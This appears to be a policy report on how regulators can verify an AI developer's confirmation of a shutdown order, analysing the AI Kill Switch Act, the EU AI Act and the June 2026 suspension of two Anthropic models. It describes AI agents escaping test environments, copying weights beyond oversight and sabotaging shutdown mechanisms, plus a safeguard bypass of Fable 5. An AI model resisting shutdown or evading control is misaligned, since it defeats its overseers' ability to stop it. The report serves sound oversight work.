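# Verifying That an AI Developer Has Carried Out a Shutdown Order

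## What a shutdown order requires and what would prove it was obeyed

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to an AI developer to stop running a model, or to cut off some or all access to it. Such orders are new. In June 2026 the US government directed the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In July two members of the House of Representatives introduced the US Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a model down. A developer that receives an order acts on it and then sends the regulator a confirmation, which is a statement that it has done so. Officials need a way to check whether the confirmation is true, but they start with little other evidence because the developer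 runs many of the machines and keeps most of the records.

How they can do that depends on where the model runs and on what exactly the order demanded.

### Where a large model runs

A trained model is a set of files that hold its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Running it to produce answers or actions is called inference. To serve many people at once, a developer loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, so what looks to a user like one model may be hundreds or thousands of running copies. The copies receive requests and return answers through network addresses called endpoints.

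Some copies run in the developer's own data centres, and some run on other companies' cloud platforms. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, in 2025 the company served its Claude models through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three families of chip. Customers build the model into their own software, but most only send requests to it and hold no copy. They may not know exactly what they depend on. The lawyer Nikki Bhargava told TechTarget in *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that large companies do not always know when a vendor has turned on an AI function. If a developer has given the weights to others, those copies run on machines that it cannot switch off.

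Developers also run copies of their models internally, increasingly as agents, which are programs that let a model carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Other copies are stored but not running, including backups, snapshots from earlier in training, and variants that a research team adapted and put aside. These copies do no harm while idle, but an engineer can load them again.

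A hypothetical developer has one large model, which it serves to the public from its own two sites in Ohio and Oregon. A cloud platform offers the same model to its own customers, on machines that the platform's staff run. Inside the company, research agents use the same weights to write and test code. At noon on a Monday, a regulator orders the developer to shut the model down, and at two o'clock the developer confirms that it has.

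### What an order may demand

The phrase "shut down" can mean several things. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear what a switch would shut off. A kill switch is the technical and organisational means a developer uses to stop a model, and it is seldom a single switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School called it "an ecosystem of actions" when speaking to Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models already in use, describes a range of increasingly severe steps, from slowing a user's requests, to suspending one customer, to retiring one version, to closing the whole platform. A shutdown order can likewise require any of these steps, and each leaves something different running.

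| What the order demands | What stops in the example | What may lawfully go on |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend some accounts | The named customers' requests | Service to everyone else, and the agent fleet |
| Disable a capability | One class of answers, wherever the model runs | Every other use of the model |
| End user access | All customers' requests in Ohio, in Oregon and on the cloud platform | The agent fleet |
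| Stop inference | Every running copy, the fleet's included | Storage of the weights, and further training |
| Full shutdown | Every running copy, plus training and derived versions | Storage of the weights |
| Delete the weights | Any future use of the copies the developer holds | Copies in other hands |

A developer can end access to a model without stopping inference. The June 2026 directive concerned access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for all customers. The terms Anthropic reported did not require it to stop running the models.

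Stopping inference is broader, but it may not end everything an agent has started. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six points at which someone could halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server on which its program runs, the servers on which the model runs, the chips, and the power supply. Halting one leaves the others running. The agent's program may carry on with instructions it has already received after the developer stops the model, and the model still answers other users if the developer stops only the program. Halting an agent at any of these points also doesn't recall messages it has sent or payments it has made.

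Full shutdown has at least a draft definition, in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The definition covered the training of a model, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. Deletion goes further, and Perez counts model-deletion orders among the powers that courts and agencies already have. But deletion is a poor choice in an emergency, because it destroys the model that investigators would want to examine and is the hardest action to verify. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the copy may be anywhere.

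### The claims inside a confirmation

When the developer in the example reports at two o'clock that it has carried out the order, it makes at least five claims.

1. The developer used the switch, at a known time. A command that an engineer gives at 12:10 does not take effect everywhere at 12:10. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, as Perez describes it, has developers document how long turning off a feature takes to reach all endpoints, and a regulator would want the same figure here.
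2. Every running copy stopped, in Ohio, in Oregon, on the cloud platform and in the agent fleet.
3. Nothing started again. This can happen without anyone intending it. Anthropic serves its models with a system called Kubernetes, according to public notes by Glenn Lockwood, and operators commonly set Kubernetes to replace any program that stops. A copy that an engineer kills by hand may be back within minutes.
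4. The shutdown covered the right versions. Product names are a bad guide. The two models in the June directive, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were one model: Fable was the public release, with filters that diverted risky requests to a weaker model, and Mythos went to a small group with some safeguards lifted. An order that named only one product would have missed the same weights under the other name.
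5. The developer kept the evidence. Without logs and a preserved copy of the weights, nobody can test the other claims later. The method of stopping matters too, because cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs, as Perez points out.

All five have to hold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which similarly divides the task of checking AI rules into subgoals, concludes that a verification regime is only as robust as the subgoal it meets worst. For example, perfect records from Ohio would not prove that the order was obeyed if the fleet was still working.

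The claims also differ in how fully they can be proved. A trustworthy log can show whether an engineer gave a command at 12:10, because that is a single event. The claim that no copy is running covers every computer that could hold the weights, so no number of failed attempts to reach the model can prove it. One successful attempt would disprove it. For example, if an official sends a request to the cloud platform at three o'clock and gets a response from the suspended model, the confirmation was wrong.

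An outsider can test a shutdown by sending requests to public endpoints to see whether the model still answers. Suppose the developer overlooked a group of copies on the cloud platform, and one request in a hundred, at random, still reaches them. The chance that *n* requests all miss those copies is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 5 per cent for 300 requests. If all 300 fail, a leak of that size is unlikely. The failures provide no evidence about the agent fleet, which has no public endpoint, or about whether the model will answer an hour later.

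If officials know every location that holds the model's weights and has the chips to run them, they can verify that no copy is running by checking each one. The remaining doubt is whether their list of locations is complete. The list is short for a model that has stayed where its developer put it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates the shutdown of systems confined to data centres as relatively straightforward, and of systems that have spread to personal computers as much more difficult. Similarly, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall in an interview that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and a global one close to impossible.

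A regulator can therefore hope to establish only a limited claim, such as that no copy of these versions ran in these four places between two o'clock and six. That is weaker than what the developer confirmed, but it would still be useful in most emergencies.

### Four ways of checking

The AI Kill Switch Act names audit, telemetry, on-site inspection and forensic review as the methods for verifying a confirmation. They give access to different evidence, some of which the developer controls much more tightly than the rest.

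An audit is a structured check of records, systems and staff statements against a stated requirement. In the example, the auditors would start from the text of the order, ask for a list of the places where the model runs, read the records of who changed what on Monday afternoon, and interview the engineers who made the changes. They would look for discrepancies, such as a cloud invoice for a location that isn't on the list. Most of these documents belong to the developer, and the witnesses work for it. Invoices and contracts are more valuable as evidence because the other party also has a copy. An audit is good at catching unintentional errors, but it is weak against a developer that has prepared a consistent false account unless the auditors obtain evidence from outside the developer.

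Telemetry means the records that machines produce automatically, such as request logs, chip use, network traffic and power draw. It can show requests in Ohio falling to zero at 12:40, and because it is continuous, it can also help show whether the system was restarted later. Lockwood lists the monitoring software that Anthropic has described using. Developers run this kind of software themselves, so they decide what it collects and what they pass on. Even an honest developer may see less than outsiders assume. Willison, commenting on Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, highlighted the company's admission that its own privacy practices had made the faults harder to investigate. The cloud platform has its own records of its machines, and power and network use can be measured from outside the developer's software.

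On-site inspection is a visit by officials or their agents to the offices or data centres where the developer holds or runs the model. Inspectors can see physical facts, and a disconnected machine is among the clearest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an operator could unplug particular chips while the rest of the building keeps its power, and that cameras or a physical inspection could verify this. If the machines stay on to serve another model, the visit proves much less, because a busy chip looks the same whatever it is running and the inspectors depend on the operator's staff to show them the software. Machines can also keep running after the grid connection is cut. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost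 the grid. Inspectors also need the operator to let them in, and a visit to one site provides no evidence about any other.

Forensic review reconstructs past events from preserved disks, logs and other traces. It can reveal things the other methods miss, such as a restart at night, a gap where someone deleted log entries, or a transfer of files large enough to be the weights. Its value depends on how soon officials copy the disks, because until then the developer can delete evidence.

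### How a shutdown falls short

The simplest failure is an honest mistake, where the developer means to stop everything but misses something. This is a particular risk in large deployments, which have many parts to shut down. According to Lockwood's notes, Anthropic sets aside separate pools of chips for very long inputs. A shutdown script written for the ordinary pools could easily miss one of these in Oregon. The developer has every reason to help find the mistake, so an audit or a few hours of telemetry will probably be enough.

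A narrow reading of the order is harder to deal with. The developer might close the endpoints in Ohio, in Oregon and on the cloud platform but leave the agent fleet running, because the order referred to "users" and the fleet has none. Every record it hands over may be accurate. Perez recounts a pause that OpenAI imposed on itself in August 2026, which shows how much can continue during a "pause". The company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, so it paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, while development continued. OpenAI was under no order and was open about the terms, but a regulator who heard only that activities had paused might have thought more had stopped. Settling this kind of dispute takes a precisely worded order rather than better telemetry.

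Both of these are partial compliance, in which some copy or version keeps running, or some user keeps access, because of an error or a narrow reading of the order. False compliance is a confirmation that the developer knows to be untrue or incomplete. In the example, the developer might keep serving the model on the cloud platform under a new name, or hand over telemetry after removing the fleet's data. It has a motive to do so, since a shutdown would make it lose revenue and fall behind competitors. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives to use a kill switch are missing even where building one is trivial. Evidence that the developer controls is of little use against a deliberate falsehood, so officials need the cloud platform's records, disks they have copied themselves, or information from an employee.

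The last kind of shortfall can occur even when the developer's confirmation is sincere and all its records are correct. In this case, one of the research agents has escaped its intended environment before noon on Monday and set up a program, or a copy of the weights, on a server that nobody at the company knows about. The system is therefore still acting after the developer stops all four deployments.

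Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs in order to finish a task. Those set-ups were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown roughly 16 per cent of the time, and only two of the 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm that Perez analysed involved a system resisting interruption. Resisting a shutdown is also easier than surviving one on somebody else's hardware. Still, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and reached the open internet, and the company took four days to trace the resulting intrusion to them. During such a delay, a developer could honestly but wrongly confirm to a regulator that it had carried out a shutdown order, and a search limited to the developer's own sites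 would not reveal the mistake.

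## What the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU AI Act provide

Officials' power to check a developer's account of a shutdown depends on the law they act under. The United States has no statute written for AI shutdown orders, but Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), on 23 July 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act is in force, and since 2 August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to order a general-purpose AI model off the EU market. The US bill contains a duty to verify a shutdown but few powers for doing so. The AI Act's powers of access are more detailed, although it doesn't require anyone to verify a shutdown.

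### The American bill in sequence

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, according to the text dated 13 July that Lieu's office posted. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to write rules requiring the largest developers to maintain working controls that can stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down.

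The rules apply to a company only if the computing power behind its system costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company offers the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue test could miss a new model if "technology" means one model rather than a product line, because a model that went on sale in January has no revenue from the year before, however large its developer is. CISA could fix this, because the bill has it update these definitions every year.

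The Secretary may issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
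- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Some supporters describe a wider power than the bill's posted text gives. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the bill lets the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Under the posted text, a risk is not enough for an order, though a loss of control counts even if nobody has been harmed.

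All four kinds exclude events during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the OpenAI breach that prompted the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The incident might fall outside the bill for both reasons. The government could reasonably answer the first by noting that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken out is no longer in one.

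An order must be proportionate to the incident and may require any of the controls the developer must maintain. After receiving an order, the developer must "as soon as practicable" preserve the weights and telemetry, notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. When CISA receives the confirmation, it must verify compliance "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review".

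| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report a covered incident | Developer | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Issue an order | Secretary | No limit |
| Preserve evidence, notify users, confirm | Developer | "As soon as practicable" |
| Verify the confirmation | CISA | No limit |
| Ask for reconsideration | Developer | 48 hours after the order |
| Decide on that request | CISA | Five days, after which silence counts as refusal |
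| Petition the federal appeals court in Washington | Developer | 60 days after the order |
| Correct a minor violation or technical defect | Developer | 30 days after its discovery |

Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, so the developer must keep the model off while the request is pending. To investigate, CISA may administer oaths, subpoena testimony and documents, and conduct inquiries abroad where the law allows. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, it may fine a developer up to $2 million a day for violations in general and up to $20 million a day for those connected with an emergency order. It may also refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to intervene.

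In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for a related bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few areas where the parties still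 agree enough for him to reconsider.

### Gaps in the duty to verify

CISA's duty to verify begins when the developer confirms that it has shut the model down. If the developer never confirms, CISA can still investigate and seek penalties, but it is not required to check whether the model is off. Tying the duty to the order instead would be a simple change, and would require CISA to check whether or not the developer has reported.

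The bill also sets no deadline for the check, and how much that matters depends on how long each method takes. It sets no standard of proof either. The bill joins the four methods with "or", so any one of them appears to be enough. For example, the developer with sites in Ohio and Oregon also has a model on a cloud platform and a fleet of internal agents. An official who reads only the Ohio request logs has used telemetry and could argue that this satisfies the duty, even though the logs contain nothing about the other three deployments.

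The confirmation has no required form. The developer does not have to list which versions of the model it stopped, where the model ran or when each copy went down. The Secretary could probably fix some of this by using the order to demand such a list, sworn to by a responsible engineer. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to an agency about a material fact, and a detailed statement is much easier to prove false than one that says only that the order has been carried out.

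The duty to notify users is evidently meant to warn people who depend on the model, but it may also help with verification. Once thousands of customers know that the model should be off, any of them can report that it still responds. Auditors could also compare the developer's list of notified operators with its list of locations, and the developer would need to explain any cloud company that appears on only one of them.

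Cloud companies are a weak point in the bill. The lawyer Nikki Bhargava told TechTarget that it covers companies that operate systems incorporating frontier models, as well as the models' developers. A large cloud platform that earns $500 million a year from a model might therefore qualify, and CISA could send it a separate order. A smaller host would fall below the threshold. CISA could still subpoena its records, since the subpoena power is not limited to covered companies. If the host refused, CISA would generally need a court to enforce the subpoena. The bill has no procedure for checking a host's machines and does not require developers to write a right of inspection into their hosting contracts.

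Under the bill's 30-day cure provision, a minor violation, or a technical defect that leads to a violation, does not count if the developer corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Suppose the developer's shutdown script missed a pool of chips. If this was an honest mistake, the provision gives the developer a reason to admit it quickly, and voluntary disclosure is also a factor in setting fines. But a developer that left the chips running on purpose would also call it a mistake. To tell the two apart, CISA would need preserved messages and change records showing when someone at the company first noticed, because testing whether the chips are now off would not reveal that. The bill also does not specify whose discovery starts the 30 days.

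The fines are large for a company near the revenue threshold. A model that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, far less than the $20 million maximum. But a model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so its developer could pay the maximum fine and still have revenue left over. A court order obtained by the Attorney General, or a criminal case against the executives who signed a false statement, would probably deter such a company more than a fine would.

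Few people outside the agency would learn the result of the verification. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the determination behind the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned, but need not report that result. The bill also exempts the non-public information that developers submit from federal and state disclosure laws. Security details are kept secret for good reasons, but the secrecy means that a former employee or a cloud company's engineer who might recognise an error in the confirmation would never see it.

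### Entering the premises

On-site inspection is one of the bill's four methods, but the text contains no express right to enter a building. A court might infer that right from the duty to inspect, but a developer could contest the inference when officials tried to enter.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the owner of a locked warehouse had been convicted for refusing to admit a fire inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction and held that inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the non-public parts of commercial premises without the owner's consent. This warrant can be easier to get than one in a criminal case, because officials can rely on reasonable standards for inspecting a type of business and don't need evidence that the particular owner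 broke the law.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court voted five to four to strike down a city ordinance that made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. It did so because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. A CISA official who demanded server logs on the spot, under threat of a fine, would face the same objection. A subpoena that the developer can challenge before facing a penalty would satisfy *Patel*, but it would cause some delay. The Court added that officers who suspect tampering may guard the records until the hearing, but this works less well for server logs than for a paper register because an administrator can delete logs remotely.

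Closely regulated industries are an exception, but by the time of *Patel* the Court had recognised only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a vehicle scrapyard. Frontier AI has nothing like their history of regulation. The government could answer that the majority in *Patel* also considered whether a business poses a clear and significant risk to the public, and that a model subject to an emergency order plainly poses one. Even so, the bill does not limit the time, place and scope of inspections, as *New York v. Burger* (1987) requires of a statute that permits them without a warrant.

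This leaves consent, a warrant, or an emergency so pressing that officials cannot wait for a judge. A developer that cares about its reputation may well consent. A judge can grant a warrant without hearing from the company, sometimes within hours. The emergency exception is strongest while the model is doing harm, but the developer can argue that the emergency has passed once it has confirmed that the model is off. The cloud platform has its own rights, which the developer cannot waive. If the platform runs the model abroad, an American warrant will not give officials access.

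Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by adding a few sentences. These might give CISA the right to enter any site that held or ran the model, let a judge issue warrants at short notice, and require developers to get their hosts' consent to inspections in advance.

CISA would also need staff to carry out inspections. Its incident-response teams examine hacked networks, which is close to forensic review. It also has some experience of regulatory visits, having inspected high-risk chemical plants until Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023. But it lost about 1,000 of its roughly 3,400 employees during 2025, and few people outside the industry have the skills to check how a developer serves a large model. The bill provides no money or posts for verification and no procedure for appointing outside experts. CISA could probably manage one audit of a cooperative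 developer with borrowed specialists, but it would probably need new staff to inspect several sites at once if the developer resisted.

### A preserved model can run again

Lieu's office says the reason for keeping forensic records is to learn from failures. Investigators will want to run the suspended model to see whether it repeats the behaviour that led to the order and whether a proposed repair works. But a developer that keeps the weights for them and has the chips can also put the model back into service. If CISA finds every deployment shut down, that is no evidence that they will stay shut down after the check.

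Because the model is preserved, a shutdown has to be verified more than once. The bill requires verification only of a single confirmation and sets no schedule of later checks, although the order has no set end date. It also does not specify who holds the preserved weights, how many copies may remain, or who may load them. A developer could comply with the preservation duty by leaving the files where they were, on servers next to the chips that ran them.

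Stricter custody would make a restart harder. The developer could gather the weights into one or two encrypted copies and give the key to a court-appointed custodian, so that nobody could load them without the custodian's help. It could also record a cryptographic hash, a short string, computed from a file, that changes if the file does. Investigators could then confirm months later that the sealed model was the one they had meant to preserve. Neither measure helps against a copy that the developer didn't declare. To find that copy in use, investigators would have to monitor chips, because a large model needs many of them to run.

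The bill requires the developer to preserve telemetry, which clearly covers existing records but may not require the developer to keep producing new ones. An empty request log after a shutdown could mean that the model is off, or only that the logging software has stopped. The logging software would therefore have to send a regular signal that it is still working. Investigators' own runs of the model would also appear in the records, so someone would have to keep a list of authorised runs. The bill's description of what an order "may include" is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could perhaps demand these measures case by case. Including them in CISA's rules would be safer, because developers could then put them in place before an emergency.

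### What the Commission can do in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

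Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. If it had ordered the developer in the example to withdraw its model, it could ask for a list of the endpoints serving Europe, the records of their closure and the contract with the cloud platform. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even through negligence, risks a fine and has no 30-day period in which to correct them first (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

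Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, after consulting a board of national representatives, either to assess compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission may appoint independent experts and may request access through application programming interfaces (channels through which other software sends requests to a model) or further technical means, including source code. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) records that detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026. The Commission's earlier draft of the rules went further than the wording of the Act, since providers might also have had to give access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS.

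Access to the hosting infrastructure would matter most for verifying a shutdown, because an expert who could view the system that assigns work to chips could see which models were loaded. An ordinary interface shows how a model behaves, which suits Article 92's main purpose of finding out whether a model is dangerous. But after a provider withdraws a model, an unresponsive interface proves only that this one interface is closed.

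Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains the power closest to a shutdown order. The Commission may request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request. In most cases a structured dialogue comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Article 94 adds procedural rights borrowed from EU product-safety law. Normally the provider gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

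All these measures concern the EU market. In the example, a withdrawal would end European customers' access, while the model would keep serving Americans from Ohio and the agent fleet would keep writing code. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether even the Act's duty to report incidents covers a model that a company uses only internally. The narrower scope makes part of the check easier, since the Commission can test public endpoints from inside Europe. But the developer has to keep Europeans out of a service that is still running, and a customer who connects through an American address may get past the block.

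The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models give the Commission no power to enter premises. The Commission does have that power under the Digital Services Act of 2022, which lets it enter the offices of very large online platforms, copy records, seal rooms and demand explanations of algorithms. Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, may allow inspections too. It gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system that a provider has built on its own model, such as a chatbot, and under EU product law those powers include unannounced inspections. Even then, inspectors could visit only sites in the EU, and in the example there are none unless the cloud platform runs the model there.

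The EU AI Act does not require the provider to confirm a withdrawal or the Commission to verify one. To check, the Commission would have to choose to use Articles 91 and 92. Customers that build on the model could help, because the Act lets them lodge complaints. Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but unlike the American bill it sets no daily rate. For a provider with a turnover of $10 billion the cap is $300 million, which the American bill's maximum fine would reach after 15 days. A provider that expected to pay the EU cap anyway would have little financial reason to comply sooner.

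On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control. He called the AI Act "fully enforced" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. By Cornelißen's account, the AI Office had sent its first formal information requests at the end of August to more than 30 providers, mostly companies with which it had no informal contact. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. It also would not comment on which versions of their models were available in the EU, which it would need to know to verify a withdrawal. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This was more useful for verification, because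 testers who know how a model behaves are better placed to recognise it if it reappears under another name.

According to The Next Web, nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used Article 93, because the AI Office publishes nothing on the subject. There is no public example of the Commission checking that a provider had withdrawn a model.

### Who should hold the power

Supporters of the American bill argue mainly that nobody should have to rely on a developer's goodwill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, points out in the sponsors' announcement that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. If the controls don't work, there will be no shutdown for CISA to verify. The bill would require developers to maintain the controls but not to demonstrate them before an emergency. California's plan to test shutdown measures in advance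 addresses this gap.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch is itself dangerous. How strong this objection is depends on who operates the switch. If officials could stop a model remotely, they would know that they had sent the command, but anyone who broke into their system could send it too. The bill avoids this by having the government give the order and the developer carry it out. But officials must then rely on the developer's word unless they can check it. Remote access for verification carries a smaller version of the same risk, which read-only access to logs would reduce.

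Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, prefers mandatory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism. Giella reports that Gates thinks AI systems cannot yet take over computers by themselves and become impossible to shut down. Whether or not he is right, monitoring would help a regulator verify that a shutdown order had been carried out. A regulator that had received usage records all year could compare Monday afternoon's drop with normal usage, and would rely less on records the developer assembled after the order.

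Lawmakers also disagree over whether states should help with the checking. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new third-party audit and incident reporting obligations on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws, and Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that stop states from setting stricter ones. The state rules would be worth keeping for verification, because an auditor who already works with the developer under state law knows where the model runs, which CISA would otherwise have to find out during the emergency.

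Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have not settled who may order a shutdown or when one is justified. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes a related criticism of the government's existing powers. As summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argues that the Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic in June showed that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it. The bill does better on this point because it ties an order to a defined incident and requires a proportionate response. Requiring the Secretary to state in each order which copies, versions and users it covers would also help verification, because the developer would have less room to interpret the order narrowly.

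## The June 2026 order to suspend two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers the evening the directive arrived. No law required officials to verify the withdrawal, because nobody had yet introduced the Kill Switch Act. But customers and cloud companies published a good deal about the shutdown, and their notices show how much a regulator could learn without the developer's help.

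### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

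Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 pm it received a formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. At 8:50 pm Anthropic announced that it had suspended access, in a notice preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At about 9:26 pm Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). An hour later APIYI (2026), which resells access to AI models, announced that it had stopped supplying Fable because AWS had paused it.

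Anthropic's notice came three and a half hours after the letter, and the AWS notice about four hours after it. Neither notice states when the last request got through. The order took effect immediately, so on a literal reading Anthropic needed a licence for every answer that Fable gave a foreign user after 5:21. There is no public sign that Commerce objected to the delay, and a few hours seems quick for a model on several companies' platforms. But the order set no deadline, so nobody could say whether Anthropic had complied in time.

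Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

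### The legal instrument and the dispute over it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting the models or transferring them to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds, a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a power to require a licence where an export might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. In principle, Anthropic could still serve Americans.

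Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the bypass a grave flaw and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its lightest models, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the department's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Amazon's report was not public, so outsiders could not judge for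 themselves how serious the bypass was.

A second dispute was about what the letter covered, and it matters more for verification. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that export law might control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any access to the running model. Each would need a different check. Officials would look at where the weights are stored and which employees can open them, read the model's output to find dangerous answers, or test who can send the model requests.

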